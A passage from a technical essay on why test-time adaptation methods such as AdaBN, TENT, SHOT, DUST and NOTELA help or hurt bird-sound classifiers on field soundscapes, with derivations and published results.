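Suppose the activations follow a normal distribution and the next layer outputs A whenever the normalized value is above zero. With the old statistics, this threshold corresponds to an activation of 1, and the classifier gets 16% of clips wrong. The new statistics raise the threshold to 1.8, so the classifier misses 42% of the clips of A and its overall error rises to 38%.

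AdaBN makes the common species, A, harder to detect. The correction for changed proportions, described earlier, would move the cutoff the other way, because A has become more likely and weaker evidence should be enough to report it. The best cutoff is an activation of about −0.1, which gives an error of 7%.

A new site usually brings both covariate and label shift, and AdaBN can't separate them, because a channel's average can rise from background noise or from more birds of one kind. For example, a channel that responds to a honeycreeper's trill would rarely be active on Xeno-canto but might often be in Hawai'i. Recomputing the mean would then subtract part of the signal that identifies the local birds.

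Boudiaf and colleagues don't specifically explain why AdaBN failed, but two patterns in their scores fit this explanation. First, AdaBN lowered mAP by an average of 9.3 points over the six sites but cmAP by only 2.5. AdaBN applies the same rescaling to every clip, so it doesn't change how the clips rank on a given channel. If each species' score depended on one channel, cmAP would stay the same and only mAP, which compares species within a clip, could fall. Real scores combine many channels, so cmAP can fall too.

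AdaBN also tended to do more damage at sites with fewer species. Across all seven sites, including the High Sierras, the rank correlation between the number of species and the loss of mAP is −0.79. Sites with fewer species probably have a more concentrated mix of classes. But there are only seven sites, and they also differ in noise and overlap.

A fairly easy way to test this directly would be to run AdaBN on the Xeno-canto clips that Hamer and colleagues matched to Powdermill's species frequencies. The matching changes the mix of species but not the style of recording, so any extra loss would come from label shift.

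### Making predictions more confident

TENT adjusts the γ and β of the normalization layers by gradient descent, to reduce the entropy of the predictions. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For softmax probabilities p_c it is

H = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

which is zero when one class has a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, still list entropy minimization among the main objectives for adapting a model during use.

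Minimizing entropy makes a model more confident. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), which studies when to have a person label data for an adapting model, gives the usual reason to expect this to improve accuracy: many shifts mainly lower a model's confidence and leave its predicted class unchanged, so sharpening such predictions would reinforce correct answers. Boudiaf and colleagues describe a geometric version of this argument, the cluster assumption. If inputs of the same class form dense groups in the network's features, a good boundary between classes should run through the gaps between groups. Inputs near a boundary get uncertain predictions, so reducing entropy moves the boundary away from them.

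Both arguments assume that an undecided prediction should become a more definite choice of class. When each species has its own sigmoid, the prediction can also become a more definite "no bird".

### How sigmoids push probabilities to zero

For one species with score z and probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the entropy of the yes-or-no prediction is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Differentiating with respect to p gives

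dH/dp = ln[(1 − p) / p] = −z

and the sigmoid has the derivative dp/dz = p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

A gradient descent step on the entropy changes the score from z to z + η z p(1 − p), where η is the step size. This moves every nonzero score further from zero. Since p = 0.5 when z = 0, every probability other than 0.5 moves towards whichever of 0 or 1 is nearer.

Suppose the model gives a faint wren a probability of 0.2. Its score is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.386, and the gradient of the entropy with respect to that score is 1.386 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.222. With a learning rate of η = 1, one step lowers the score to −1.608 and the probability to 0.167. After ten steps the probability is below 0.04. The entropy has fallen as intended, but the model now gives a very low probability to a bird that is present.

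Entropy minimization pushes probabilities hardest when they are about 0.18 or 0.82, and it hardly moves a probability of 0.001. It therefore acts hardest on the kind of weak detection that a distant bird might produce.

The result is different with softmax, where the gradient is

dH/dz_c = −p_c (ln p_c + H)

These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so descent can't lower every score at once. Take the earlier example of three species with scores of −1, −3 and −3. One step with η = 1 changes the probabilities as follows:

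| | First species | Second species | Third species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, before | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Softmax, after | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoids, before | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sigmoids, after | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

As TENT assumes, the correct species could still rank first in every clip in this example, with noise reducing only its confidence. Minimizing entropy would then restore that confidence with a softmax but reduce it further with the sigmoids.

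TENT can lower the score of even a confident detection, because it changes γ and β, which all species share, and so can't adjust each species' score separately. Consider an extreme case in which it could only add the same constant to every score. Suppose a clip has one species at a probability of 0.7 and 19 others at 0.05 each. The first species' entropy gradient pushes the constant up with a magnitude of 0.18, while the others' gradients push it down with a combined magnitude of 2.66. Over five updates with η = 0.1, the first species' probability drops from 0.70 to 0.65, 0.59, 0.55, 0.50 and then 0.47. Once it is below 0.5, its own entropy gradient pushes it down too.

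### Low confidence on soundscapes

This mechanism requires most probabilities for the birds present to be below one half. Boudiaf and colleagues plotted the distribution of the model's probabilities for several species and found much lower confidence on soundscapes than on focal recordings. After entropy minimization, the probabilities collapsed towards zero.

Distance alone could cause entropy minimization to raise the probabilities of near calls and lower those of distant ones. In the playback experiment by Gharibyan and Krishnamachari, BirdNET's average confidence in the right species dropped with distance from well above one half to well below it, although it still ranked most of the distant calls correctly. BirdNET is a different classifier from the EfficientNet, so this example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure its effect in the EfficientNet.

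Lower probabilities alone don't explain TENT's lower mAP. If each score moved separately according to the formula above, the scores would keep their order at any ordinary step size, and mAP and cmAP would not change. At Sapsucker Woods, cmAP fell from 33.7 to 14.0, so TENT must have changed the order a great deal. This is probably again because all species share γ and β. A change that lowers thousands of outputs can also erase features that separate one bird from another. Nobody appears to have checked whether this happens in the bird classifier.

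TENT's damage could also come partly from recomputing the normalization statistics, as AdaBN does. But Boudiaf and colleagues also tried keeping the source statistics, and TENT didn't improve the model in any configuration. Recomputed statistics are therefore not the only obstacle, though the published scores don't show how much recomputation and entropy minimization each contribute.

Boudiaf and colleagues attribute TENT's failure to a combination of extreme shift, low confidence and multi-label outputs. They tested only the last of these:

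| Possible cause | Evidence from Boudiaf and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Multi-label outputs, which allow every probability to reach zero | Tested: with softmax on single-species segments, TENT and AdaBN still failed at several sites |
| Low confidence on soundscapes | Observed, but not varied independently |
| The severity of the shift | Proposed |
| Very unequal species frequencies | Proposed |
| Different songs and calls within a species | Proposed |
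| Sound instead of images | Proposed |

The softmax test means that the sigmoid derivation can explain only part of the harm. Another form of collapse must be possible when the probabilities have to sum to one.

### How softmax predictions collapse

With softmax, a model can reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every input. *ZeroSiam* (2025), which proposes a method for preventing this collapse, identifies two shortcuts to low entropy. The model can make all its scores larger, which increases confidence without improving the ranking of classes, or it can align its scores with one dominant class.

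*CAMA* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, gives a simple proof of how the second shortcut leads to collapse. Entropy is always at least −ln of the largest probability, so the largest probability is at least exp(−H). Suppose that every input in a batch ranks the same class first. Averaging over the batch gives

average probability of that class ≥ exp(−average entropy)

If the average entropy is 1, the class has an average probability of at least 0.37. If training reduces the average entropy to 0.1, this probability is at least 0.90. At zero entropy, the model gives the class a probability of 1 for every input.

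Minimizing entropy also tends to preserve whichever class the model initially ranks first. *CAMA* shows that a gradient step on the scores widens the gap between the top class and each of the others, so the top class stays first. This holds when each input's scores can change independently of other inputs' scores. In TENT, shared parameters link the scores across inputs, so a bias that begins in some inputs can also spread to inputs that initially ranked another class first.

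This can happen even when the predictions in a batch don't all agree at first. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which is mainly about medical images, tracks TENT on corrupted photographs, where the predictions start out biased towards some classes and concentrate on a single class within a few hundred batches. The paper's remedy gives less weight to classes that the model predicts often, which gradually spreads the predictions out again.

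Reducing the weight of frequent predictions could introduce errors when classifying bird recordings. If 90% of the clips at a site contain one species, frequent predictions of that species are correct. Without labels, it is hard to tell whether a model predicts a species often because the model is biased or because the species is common.

### Spoken words in noise

An experiment on speech can help separate some of these causes, because each clip contains exactly one word. In *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise*, Shao, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained networks on clean recordings and tested them on words mixed with household noise. They ran TENT on a ResNet-50, a standard image network with batch normalization, and also tried recomputing the statistics without any training, much as AdaBN does. Both methods adapted to a batch of test clips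 and then classified it.

One of their datasets, AudioMNIST, consists of spoken digits. The other, Speech Commands, has 30 different words. They first tested on its published test set of 6,835 clips, then randomly divided its 51,088 training clips into new training, validation and test sets.

The table gives error rates with the noise of someone washing dishes. The paper's tables disagree about some results, so this one includes only adapted error rates that match:

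| Test data | Signal-to-noise ratio | No adaptation | Recomputed statistics | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, published split | 10 dB | 33.07% | 82.74% | 77.32% |
| Speech Commands, published split | 3 dB | 51.63% | 85.87% | 82.75% |
| Speech Commands, random split | 10 dB | 26.68% | 22.97% | 18.27% |
| Speech Commands, random split | 3 dB | 45.07% | 39.66% | 33.52% |
| AudioMNIST | 10 dB | 67.86% | 19.34% | 17.23% |

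On the published split at 10 dB, TENT raised the error from 33.07% to 77.32%. On the random split, with the same words and the same kind of noise, it reduced the error from 26.68% to 18.27%. Recomputing the statistics alone also raised the error on the published split and reduced it on the random split, so entropy minimization probably isn't the main problem on the published split. In every row, TENT's extra training brought the error a few points below that of recomputation alone.

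Shao and colleagues found the same pattern with artificial Gaussian noise, so the type of noise doesn't explain the reversal either. TENT's error under Gaussian noise was 62.19% on the published split and 10.86% on the random one.

They suggest that the random split changed the data distribution by reducing the number of classes, but this is hard to reconcile with their figures. The three parts of the random split add up to all 51,088 original training clips, so all 30 words should remain. They also tested a version of the published split with only the ten spoken digits, and TENT still had an error of 58.11% under Gaussian noise, compared with 15.32% on AudioMNIST, which contains the same ten digits.

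The random split may be easier because it probably puts the same speakers in both training and test data. But at 10 dB the two splits differ by only about six points without adaptation, compared with 59 after TENT.

### Batches that contain one class

The order of the test clips could explain a difference of this size. In the earlier example, the channel has an average activation of 2 for A and 0 for B. If a batch contains only A, its mean is 2, so a typical clip of A normalizes to (2 − 2) / 1 = 0. If the next batch contains only B, its mean is 0, and a typical clip of B also normalizes to 0. The channel then no longer distinguishes the two classes, although it separates them well in a mixed batch.

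The published test set of Speech Commands averages about 228 clips per word. If the clips arrived grouped by word, most small batches would contain a single word, and recomputing the statistics for each batch would remove much of the information about which word it was. A random split would tend to avoid this problem by mixing the words, provided the clips stayed in random order.

The Speech Commands loader in PyTorch reads the published test clips in the order of a fixed list. If that list is grouped by word, it would produce such batches unless the experimenters shuffled it. Shao and colleagues don't state the order they used, so this remains a hypothesis. Repeating the experiment with the test clips shuffled would settle it.

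The results for a third method, CoNMix, also fit the hypothesis. CoNMix adapts to the whole test set before classifying anything, and its network uses group normalization, which calculates statistics from each input separately. At 10 dB, it reduced the error from 11.51% to 8.49% on the published split and from 12.77% to 9.42% on the random split. However, CoNMix also has a different network and training objective, so these results don't isolate the effect of order.

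A batch of 64 consecutive five-second soundscape clips covers just over five minutes, and one wren may sing for most of that time. A classifier adapted on the recorder would therefore often compute its normalization statistics from a single species. Adapting on a large, shuffled collection avoids this, but the overall mix of species still differs from the mix in training.

*Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (Yuan, 2023) had already proposed a method, RoTTA, for image streams in which neighbouring inputs are related. RoTTA estimates the normalization statistics more robustly and keeps a class-balanced memory of recent inputs. Without labels, it has to balance that memory using the model's own predictions. When a bird classifier gives no class a probability above one half, it isn't obvious which class a clip should count towards.

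Another approach is to adapt only on inputs with low entropy. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), which extends the earlier method SAR, does this to remove large and noisy gradients. It also looks for parameter values around which the entropy stays low, so that a single bad update does less damage. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) compares TENT with EATA, which likewise selects reliable inputs but also skips redundant ones and limits how much the model forgets.

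With sigmoids, however, low entropy can mean that the classifier gives every species a low probability. For example, if the probabilities for three species in one clip are 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05, their entropies sum to 1.07. If all three are 0.01 in another clip, the sum is only 0.17. A filter that selects for low entropy would discard the first clip, which probably contains a bird, and keep the second, apparently empty one for training.

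Replacing batch normalization doesn't prevent collapse. *Effortless Active Labeling* (Wang, 2025) reports that TENT, applied to a network with group normalization, had errors above 95% on photographs with noise, blur or fog. The source model's average error was 69.4%.

### Label shift without any other change

Changing only the class frequencies is the clearest way to test whether label shift causes harmful adaptation. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026) did this in *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections*, using clean photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They drew streams of 5,000 images in which the most common class was 1, 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest. They compared seven adaptation methods, including SAR and EATA, with the source model.

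| Ratio of most to least common class | Source accuracy | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.32% | 0.14 points | 0.26 points |
| 10 | 86.16% | 0.50 points | None |
| 100 | 84.86% | 0.48 points | 0.06 points |

No method lost more than half a point, so label shift doesn't always make adaptation harmful. But this is weak evidence about the methods that failed on birds, because neither TENT nor AdaBN was among the seven. The network was also a vision transformer, which normalizes each input separately, so the class mix couldn't distort its statistics as it does with batch normalization.

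The label shift was also much milder than a ratio of 100 suggests. With 1,000 classes, the most common class made up less than 0.5% of the stream, or about 23 of the 5,000 images. In the soundscapes, over 99% of the classifier's species never occur. The photographs were also clean, and the source model classified about 85% of them correctly, so it was presumably far more confident initially than a bird classifier is on a windy recording. A closer test would use a network with batch normalization and draw every input from a few dozen of its classes, first with clean recordings and then with noisy ones.

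## Why training on the model's own predictions helps at some sites and fails at others

Unlabelled soundscapes can also serve as training data if the classifier supplies the labels itself. This is self-training, and each label that comes from the model is a pseudo-label. The loop has four steps:

1. Run the current model on the unlabelled clips.
2. Select the predictions to use as labels.
3. Train the model to reproduce them.
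4. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

Boudiaf and colleagues tested five existing methods of this kind and built a sixth, NOTELA. All five raised mAP and cmAP on the High Sierras recordings used to choose their settings, but none raised both scores at all six test sites.

Self-training resembles entropy minimization because a model that trains on its own most likely answers becomes more confident in them. The model gives the faint wren a probability p of 0.2, so its most likely answer is "no wren" and the pseudo-label y is 0. Training then changes the wren's score in proportion to y − p, which is −0.2, almost the same as the −0.222 from minimizing entropy.

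### When errors shrink and when they grow

A network that memorized every pseudo-label separately would gain nothing from them. Self-training can correct mistakes because a network tends to respond to similar clips in similar ways, so the labels of many clips influence the prediction for each one. A majority vote among three similar clips is a crude model of this. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the vote is wrong whenever two or three of the labels are:

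new error = 3e²(1 − e) + e³

An error rate of 10% shrinks to 2.8%, while one of 60% grows to 64.8%. The turning point is 50%.

Now suppose that 70% of the wren clips at a site are clear and 30% are faint. The source model mislabels 10% of the clear clips and 60% of the faint ones. If clear clips resemble only other clear clips, and faint clips only other faint ones, repeated voting gives these error rates:

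| Round | Clear clips | Faint clips | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 64.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 71.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 0% | 80.3% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 89.9% | 27.0% |
| 5 | 0% | 97.2% | 29.1% |

The overall error falls at first because the model quickly improves on the clear clips. It then rises above its starting value as the model stops recognizing the faint wrens it used to identify.

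As the example shows, the source model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether self-training will work. The outcome depends on whether wrong labels outnumber right ones among clips that resemble each other. The example is simplified, since real training is not a vote and a bird classifier's mistakes are not independent. One long gust, for instance, can hide the wren in several clips.

### What theory requires

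Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved a guarantee based on a similar idea. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as a little added noise, could make them coincide. Their guarantee has three conditions:

- In every class, fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong.
- Within a class, the neighbourhood of any small group of inputs is more than three times as large as the group, or covers the whole class. They call this expansion.
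- Small changes rarely turn an input of one class into an input of another.

The training objective must also reward the model for giving the same answer to an input and to slightly altered versions of it. The error of the best model under that objective then satisfies

new error ≤ [2 / (c − 1)] · old error + [2c / (c − 1)] · μ

Here μ bounds the share of inputs that a small change could move into another class. c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1/a, where a is the largest share of wrong labels in any class.

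Suppose μ is 1% and expansion is strong enough that 1/a is the smaller number. If the worst class has 10% wrong labels and the average is 8%, the bound on the new error is 4%. If the worst class has 30% wrong labels and the average is 20%, the bound is also 20%, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

The faint wrens in the table violate the expansion condition because all their neighbours are other faint wrens, so the group has no correctly labelled neighbours outside it. Real soundscapes also violate the assumption that each input has exactly one class. Even on clips with a single species, Boudiaf and colleagues' source model was right only 15% to 51% of the time, depending on the site. At least one class at every site must therefore have had more than a third of its labels wrong. Self-training may still work there, since Wei and colleagues' conditions are sufficient but not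 necessary. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, describes a proof that a simpler model, a linear two-class classifier, converges to the truth, but this result also depends on where the model starts.

Methods for learning from noisy labels usually assume that the right label is the most likely one for every input, which is reasonable when the noise comes from careless annotators. Yi, Xu and colleagues (2023) proved in *When Source-Free Domain Adaptation Meets Learning with Noisy Labels* that a source model's predictions under shift can break this assumption, because the model can be wrong almost every time in some regions of the input space.

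Suppose a model separates two species by a single feature. Clips of the first species cluster tightly around 0, clips of the second around 2, and the model's boundary is at 1. If noise adds 0.8 to every value, most clips of the first species stay below the boundary, and training on the model's labels for them can correct the rest. If noise adds 1.2, most clips of the first species cross the boundary, and training on the majority label makes the model misclassify the whole cluster.

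Yi and colleagues also looked for such mistakes in VisDA-C, where a classifier trained on synthetic images has to label photographs. In every class, a large share of the neighbouring photographs had misleading pseudo-labels, some with a confidence above 0.75.

### Filtering by confidence or agreement

The simplest method, known simply as pseudo-labelling, takes the most likely answer as the label and can discard answers below a confidence threshold. Boudiaf and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. With sigmoids, each species has two answers, "present" and "absent". If a threshold of 0.9 applies to each species separately, a wren with a probability of 0.3 gets no label, but one with a probability of 0.05 is labelled "absent". The threshold therefore excludes moderately faint birds from training, but the model is still trained to mark very faint ones as absent.

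Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units, so repeated runs on the same input give slightly different predictions. DUST (dropout-based uncertainty-driven self-training) keeps a label only if the predictions from several such runs stay close to the prediction without dropout.

Speech recognition was its original use. Khurana, Moritz and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Driven Self-Training*, trained a recognizer on people reading newspaper text and adapted it to TED talks. Before adaptation, its word error rate on the talks was 35.0%. One round of self-training on 100,000 unlabelled utterances gave these results:

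| Filter | Utterances kept | Word error in kept labels | Word error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7,000 | 14% | 30.0% |
| Moderate | 38,000 | 25% | 26.8% |
| None | 100,000 | 42% | 27.7% |

The strict filter produced the cleanest labels but the worst recognizer of the three, because it left too little data. The moderate filter was slightly better than no filter. After five rounds with the moderate filter, the error had fallen to 21.1%, compared with 13.9% for a recognizer that also had true labels for the talks.

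Every round also included the original labelled speech, which probably limited how far mistakes could spread. Someone who has only a downloaded bird classifier can't do this because they don't have the labelled recordings it was trained on.

A model's predictions can agree across runs and still be wrong. For example, a model that gives a faint wren probabilities of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04 in three runs consistently labels it absent. A follow-up, *On Unsupervised Uncertainty-Driven Speech Pseudo-Label Filtering and Model Calibration* (2022), found that DUST's original filter can fail when the source and target differ severely. The filter's success correlated strongly with the model's calibration, meaning how closely its confidence matched its accuracy. This is a concern for soundscapes, where the bird classifier's confidence drops sharply.

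### Using clusters and neighbours

A model's features may group clips of the same species together even when its probabilities are unreliable. Two of the methods use this grouping to correct pseudo-labels.

SHOT (source hypothesis transfer) comes from Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*. It freezes the last layer, which converts features to scores, and trains the rest of the network. To produce labels, it calculates a centroid for each class, which is the average of the features of all target inputs, weighted by the probability of that class:

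centroid of class k = Σ_i p_ik g_i / Σ_i p_ik

Here g_i stands for the features of input i and p_ik for its probability of class k. SHOT gives each input the label of its nearest centroid, then recomputes the centroids from these labels and assigns the labels again.

Liang and colleagues give the example of an image with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 that belongs to the second class. Minimizing entropy could push the first class's probability to 1, but SHOT labels the image correctly if its features lie closer to the second class's centroid. Low confidence also need not shift the centroids, since halving every wren probability leaves the wren centroid unchanged.

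However, a species that doesn't live at the site still gets a centroid, which is an average of other birds' clips weighted by the tiny probabilities the model gives that species. The Hawai'i test set has 27 species, so its clips could also be assigned to any of 10,905 centroids for absent species. For targets that contain only some of the source classes, Liang and colleagues discard centroids with very few inputs.

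*Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced neighbourhood reciprocity clustering (NRC), which trains each input's prediction to match those of its nearest neighbours in feature space. In the paper's example from an image benchmark, about 75% of nearest neighbours had the right label. The share was higher for mutual neighbours, which are inputs that are each among the other's nearest neighbours. NRC therefore gives mutual neighbours a weight of 1 and other neighbours a weight of 0.1. It also includes neighbours of neighbours, with a weight of 0.1.

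### The assumption of balanced classes

Both SHOT and NRC could reach a perfect score on these objectives by assigning every input to one class. To prevent this, each adds a penalty that is lowest when the model predicts all classes equally often. With q_k as the average probability of class k over the target data and K as the number of classes, the penalty is, up to a constant,

Σ_k q_k ln(q_k / (1/K))

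This works well on benchmarks where the classes are roughly balanced. But suppose one of two species accounts for 90% of the clips at a site. A perfect classifier has average probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its penalty is 0.37. It can reduce the penalty to zero only by assigning 40% of the clips to the wrong species.

Absent species make the problem much worse. With softmax over all 10,932 species, giving each an equal share of the predictions would leave the 27 species in Hawai'i with only 0.25% in total. With sigmoids, a literal version of the penalty would favour predicting each species in half of the clips. Boudiaf and colleagues don't specify which version they used for birds.

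Liang and colleagues recognized this problem and removed the balance penalty when the target contained only some of the source classes. Boudiaf and colleagues did not try removing it when they tuned SHOT. Pseudo-labelling, DUST and the dropout student have no such penalty, but common species still supply most of their labels.

### Adding noise to the student

The dropout student uses the same network as teacher and student. The teacher predicts labels without dropout, and the student is trained to reproduce them with dropout on. This is a simplified form of Noisy Student, an earlier method from image recognition.

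If the network recognizes a wren by a high harmonic and a rhythm, dropout will sometimes remove the units that respond to the harmonic. The student then has to make the same prediction from the rhythm alone. This could help with distant birds, whose high harmonics often don't reach the recorder. Nobody appears to have checked whether the bird classifier learns this way.

The labels can also be soft, so the student copies the teacher's probability instead of a yes or no. If the teacher gives a faint wren 0.2 and the student gives it 0.1, y − p is +0.1 and the student's score rises. If the student gives it 0.3, the score falls by a similar amount. A hard label of 0 would lower the score in both cases. Soft labels may therefore explain why Boudiaf and colleagues found this approach less sensitive to low confidence than entropy minimization. But without dropout or some other change to the labels,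 y and p would be identical and the model would learn nothing.

### Results at the six sites

The table gives mAP followed by cmAP, in per cent. Scores below the source model's are in bold.

| Site | Source model | Pseudo-labelling | SHOT | DUST | NRC | Dropout student | NOTELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 56.2 / 36.4 | 62.8 / 39.3 | 57.8 / 37.8 | 60.4 / **35.1** | 59.0 / 38.0 | 60.5 / 37.2 | 66.0 / 40.0 |
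| Powdermill | 50.9 / 33.0 | 57.8 / 33.3 | 53.7 / 33.1 | 51.2 / **31.5** | 53.9 / 33.3 | **49.2** / 33.3 | 62.0 / 34.7 |
| Hawai'i | 51.8 / 33.2 | **28.0** / **25.6** | 57.7 / **29.1** | 61.0 / 35.7 | **37.8** / **28.7** | 62.8 / 36.4 | 65.5 / 36.2 |
| Caples | 48.7 / 41.8 | 54.0 / 43.8 | 52.1 / 43.7 | 54.1 / **40.3** | 51.0 / 43.5 | 56.0 / **41.7** | 58.5 / 44.7 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 53.0 / 33.7 | **38.6** / **30.6** | **43.9** / **24.9** | 57.2 / **32.3** | 60.0 / 39.3 | 59.2 / **33.2** | 67.1 / 42.7 |
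| Colombia | 46.6 / 38.5 | 47.6 / 39.6 | 46.6 / 39.3 | 49.5 / **35.6** | 47.0 / 39.5 | **44.5** / 41.6 | 50.6 / 44.7 |

Pseudo-labelling raised mAP from 56.2 to 62.8 in the Sierra Nevada but cut it from 51.8 to 28.0 in Hawai'i. One possible reason is that nearly half of the Hawaiian species have fewer than 50 training files, so the model may start with mostly wrong labels for them.

The balance penalty doesn't explain which sites fail. NRC, which has the penalty, did badly in Hawai'i, but so did pseudo-labelling, which doesn't have it. SHOT also has the penalty, yet its mAP there rose by 5.9 points. SHOT did worst at Sapsucker Woods, the site with the most species, where NRC gained 7 points.

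Another possible explanation is that recomputing the normalization statistics damaged pseudo-labelling and NRC in Hawai'i. They scored 28.0 and 37.8 there, not far from TENT's 32.4 and the 30.7 of AdaBN, which only recomputes those statistics. The other self-training methods all scored above 57. The settings search allowed each method to keep the source statistics or recompute them, but Boudiaf and colleagues don't report which they chose. Repeating pseudo-labelling in Hawai'i with the source statistics would test this explanation. Recomputed statistics wouldn't explain the results at Sapsucker Woods, where AdaBN lost under 4 points of mAP and pseudo-labelling lost more than 14.

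### Why DUST's gains may miss rare species

DUST raised mAP at every site, though only from 50.9 to 51.2 at Powdermill. It lowered cmAP at every site except Hawai'i. *In search of a generalizable method for source-free domain adaptation* (Triantafillou and Boudiaf, 2023), which summarizes the same study, states that no existing method consistently outperformed the source model. For DUST, that is true only if cmAP is considered as well as mAP.

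mAP can rise simply because a model ranks the site's common species higher in every clip, which leaves cmAP unchanged. A fall in cmAP means that, for the average species, the clips that contain it now rank lower among all the clips.

DUST's filter could cause training to fail at some sites by discarding most labels for rare birds. Suppose a site has 900 clips of a common species and 10 of a rare one. If 60% of the common bird's detections are consistent enough to pass the filter but only 10% of the rare bird's are, training gets 540 positive labels for the common bird and one for the rare bird. The ratio of common to rare rises from 90:1 to 540:1, and the rare bird's other nine clips may be labeled "absent".

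Boudiaf and colleagues published no scores for individual species, so the lower cmAP doesn't prove that scores for rare species fell the most. Still, based on these averages, someone searching soundscapes for one uncommon bird would do better with the source model than with DUST at five of the six sites.

### Gains that disappear during training

Boudiaf and colleagues also tracked mAP on the test clips throughout adaptation. Several methods improved, levelled off and then got worse. This happened to the dropout student and DUST at Powdermill, and to NRC in Hawai'i. The dropout student's final mAP of 49.2 at Powdermill is therefore probably lower than its peak. Stopping at the peak would have required labels from the site.

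Yi and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in accuracy on images. They labelled the target images once with the source model and trained on those fixed labels. Within the first few batches, the classifier became more accurate than its own labels, because it had learned the patterns that most of the labels shared. It then began to memorize individual wrong labels, and its accuracy fell towards that of the labels.

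They also proved that an early improvement of this kind can occur in a simple case with two classes and a linear classifier. If at most half of the labels are wrong and the classes form tight clusters, the classifier gets most of the mislabelled examples right at some point in training.

If the labels stay fixed, a model that memorizes them all ends up about as accurate as it was at the start. Most of the methods tested on birds update their labels during training, so a mistake can become part of the next set of labels and accuracy can fall below the source model's, as in the voting example.

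One remedy is to keep each prediction close to the average of the model's earlier predictions for the same input. Yi and colleagues did this with an existing technique, early learning regularization, which raised SHOT's average per-class accuracy on VisDA-C from 82.9% to 84.1%. The average has to update with every batch because the classifiers memorized wrong labels so quickly that correcting labels once per pass through the data worked much less well.

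### How NOTELA combines noise and neighbours

NOTELA (noisy student teacher with Laplacian adjustment) extends the dropout student by also using each clip's neighbours in feature space. Triantafillou and Boudiaf suspected that the dropout student collapsed at some sites because the source model's confidence was so low there. The features might still show which clips are alike, and they change more slowly during training than the predictions do.

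Write y_ic for the pseudo-label of clip i and class c, and p̃_ic for the student's prediction with dropout. NOTELA minimizes the average over clips of

−Σ_c y_ic ln p̃_ic + α Σ_c y_ic ln y_ic − λ Σ_j w_ij Σ_c y_ic y_jc

The first term makes the student match the labels. The second controls how soft the labels are, and the third rewards similar labels for neighbouring clips. For birds, each species has two classes, "present" and "absent", and the objective sums these terms over all species.

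The weight w_ij is 1/d if clips i and j are on each other's lists of k nearest neighbours, where d is the number of such mutual neighbours, and zero otherwise. Boudiaf and colleagues tried k values of 5, 10 and 15. Requiring neighbours to be mutual removes many misleading links. For example, a windy clip with no close match may have a wren clip on its list, but the wren clip's list will probably contain other wrens. If the windy clip has no mutual neighbours, its label depends only on the model's prediction for it.

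Training alternates between updating the labels and updating the network. To update the labels, NOTELA holds the network fixed and replaces the neighbours' unknown labels y_jc with their current predictions p_jc, calculated without dropout. Setting the derivative with respect to y_ic to zero gives

−ln p_ic + α(ln y_ic + 1) − λ Σ_j w_ij p_jc + γ_i = 0

where γ_i is a constant that makes the labels sum to one. Solving for the label,

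y_ic ∝ p_ic^(1/α) · exp[(λ/α) Σ_j w_ij p_jc]

so each label combines the model's own prediction with the average prediction for the clip's mutual neighbours. Boudiaf and colleagues set λ equal to α. With a sigmoid for each species, the formula then simplifies to

ln[y / (1 − y)] = z/α + 2m − 1

where z is the species' score in the clip and m is its average probability among the mutual neighbours.

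If the model gives a clip a 0.4 probability of containing a wren and α = 1, the clip's wren label becomes 0.55 when its neighbours average 0.8, and 0.23 when they average 0.1. The neighbours can therefore raise a faint bird's label above 0.5 only if the model is fairly confident that they contain the same bird. A lower α pushes labels closer to 0 or 1 and reduces the neighbours' influence. At α = 0.1, the other value that Boudiaf and colleagues tried, neighbours can reverse a label only if the model's probability is between about 0.475 and 0.525.

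Boudiaf and colleagues removed each part of NOTELA in turn on the High Sierras recordings:

| Version | mAP | cmAP |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 63.8 | 46.9 |
| NOTELA without dropout | 61.3 | 33.3 |
| NOTELA with hard labels | 72.1 | 49.4 |
| NOTELA without neighbours | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| Full NOTELA | 78.1 | 54.4 |

Dropout matters most, since without it NOTELA is worse than the source model and cmAP drops by 13.6 points. This may be because of the label formula. If α is 1 and there is no dropout, the label differs from the prediction only through the neighbours, and it is lower than the prediction whenever the neighbours average less than one half. Training would then lower the predictions for most species in most clips. But dropout doesn't remove that pressure, so this can't fully explain why the complete method works.

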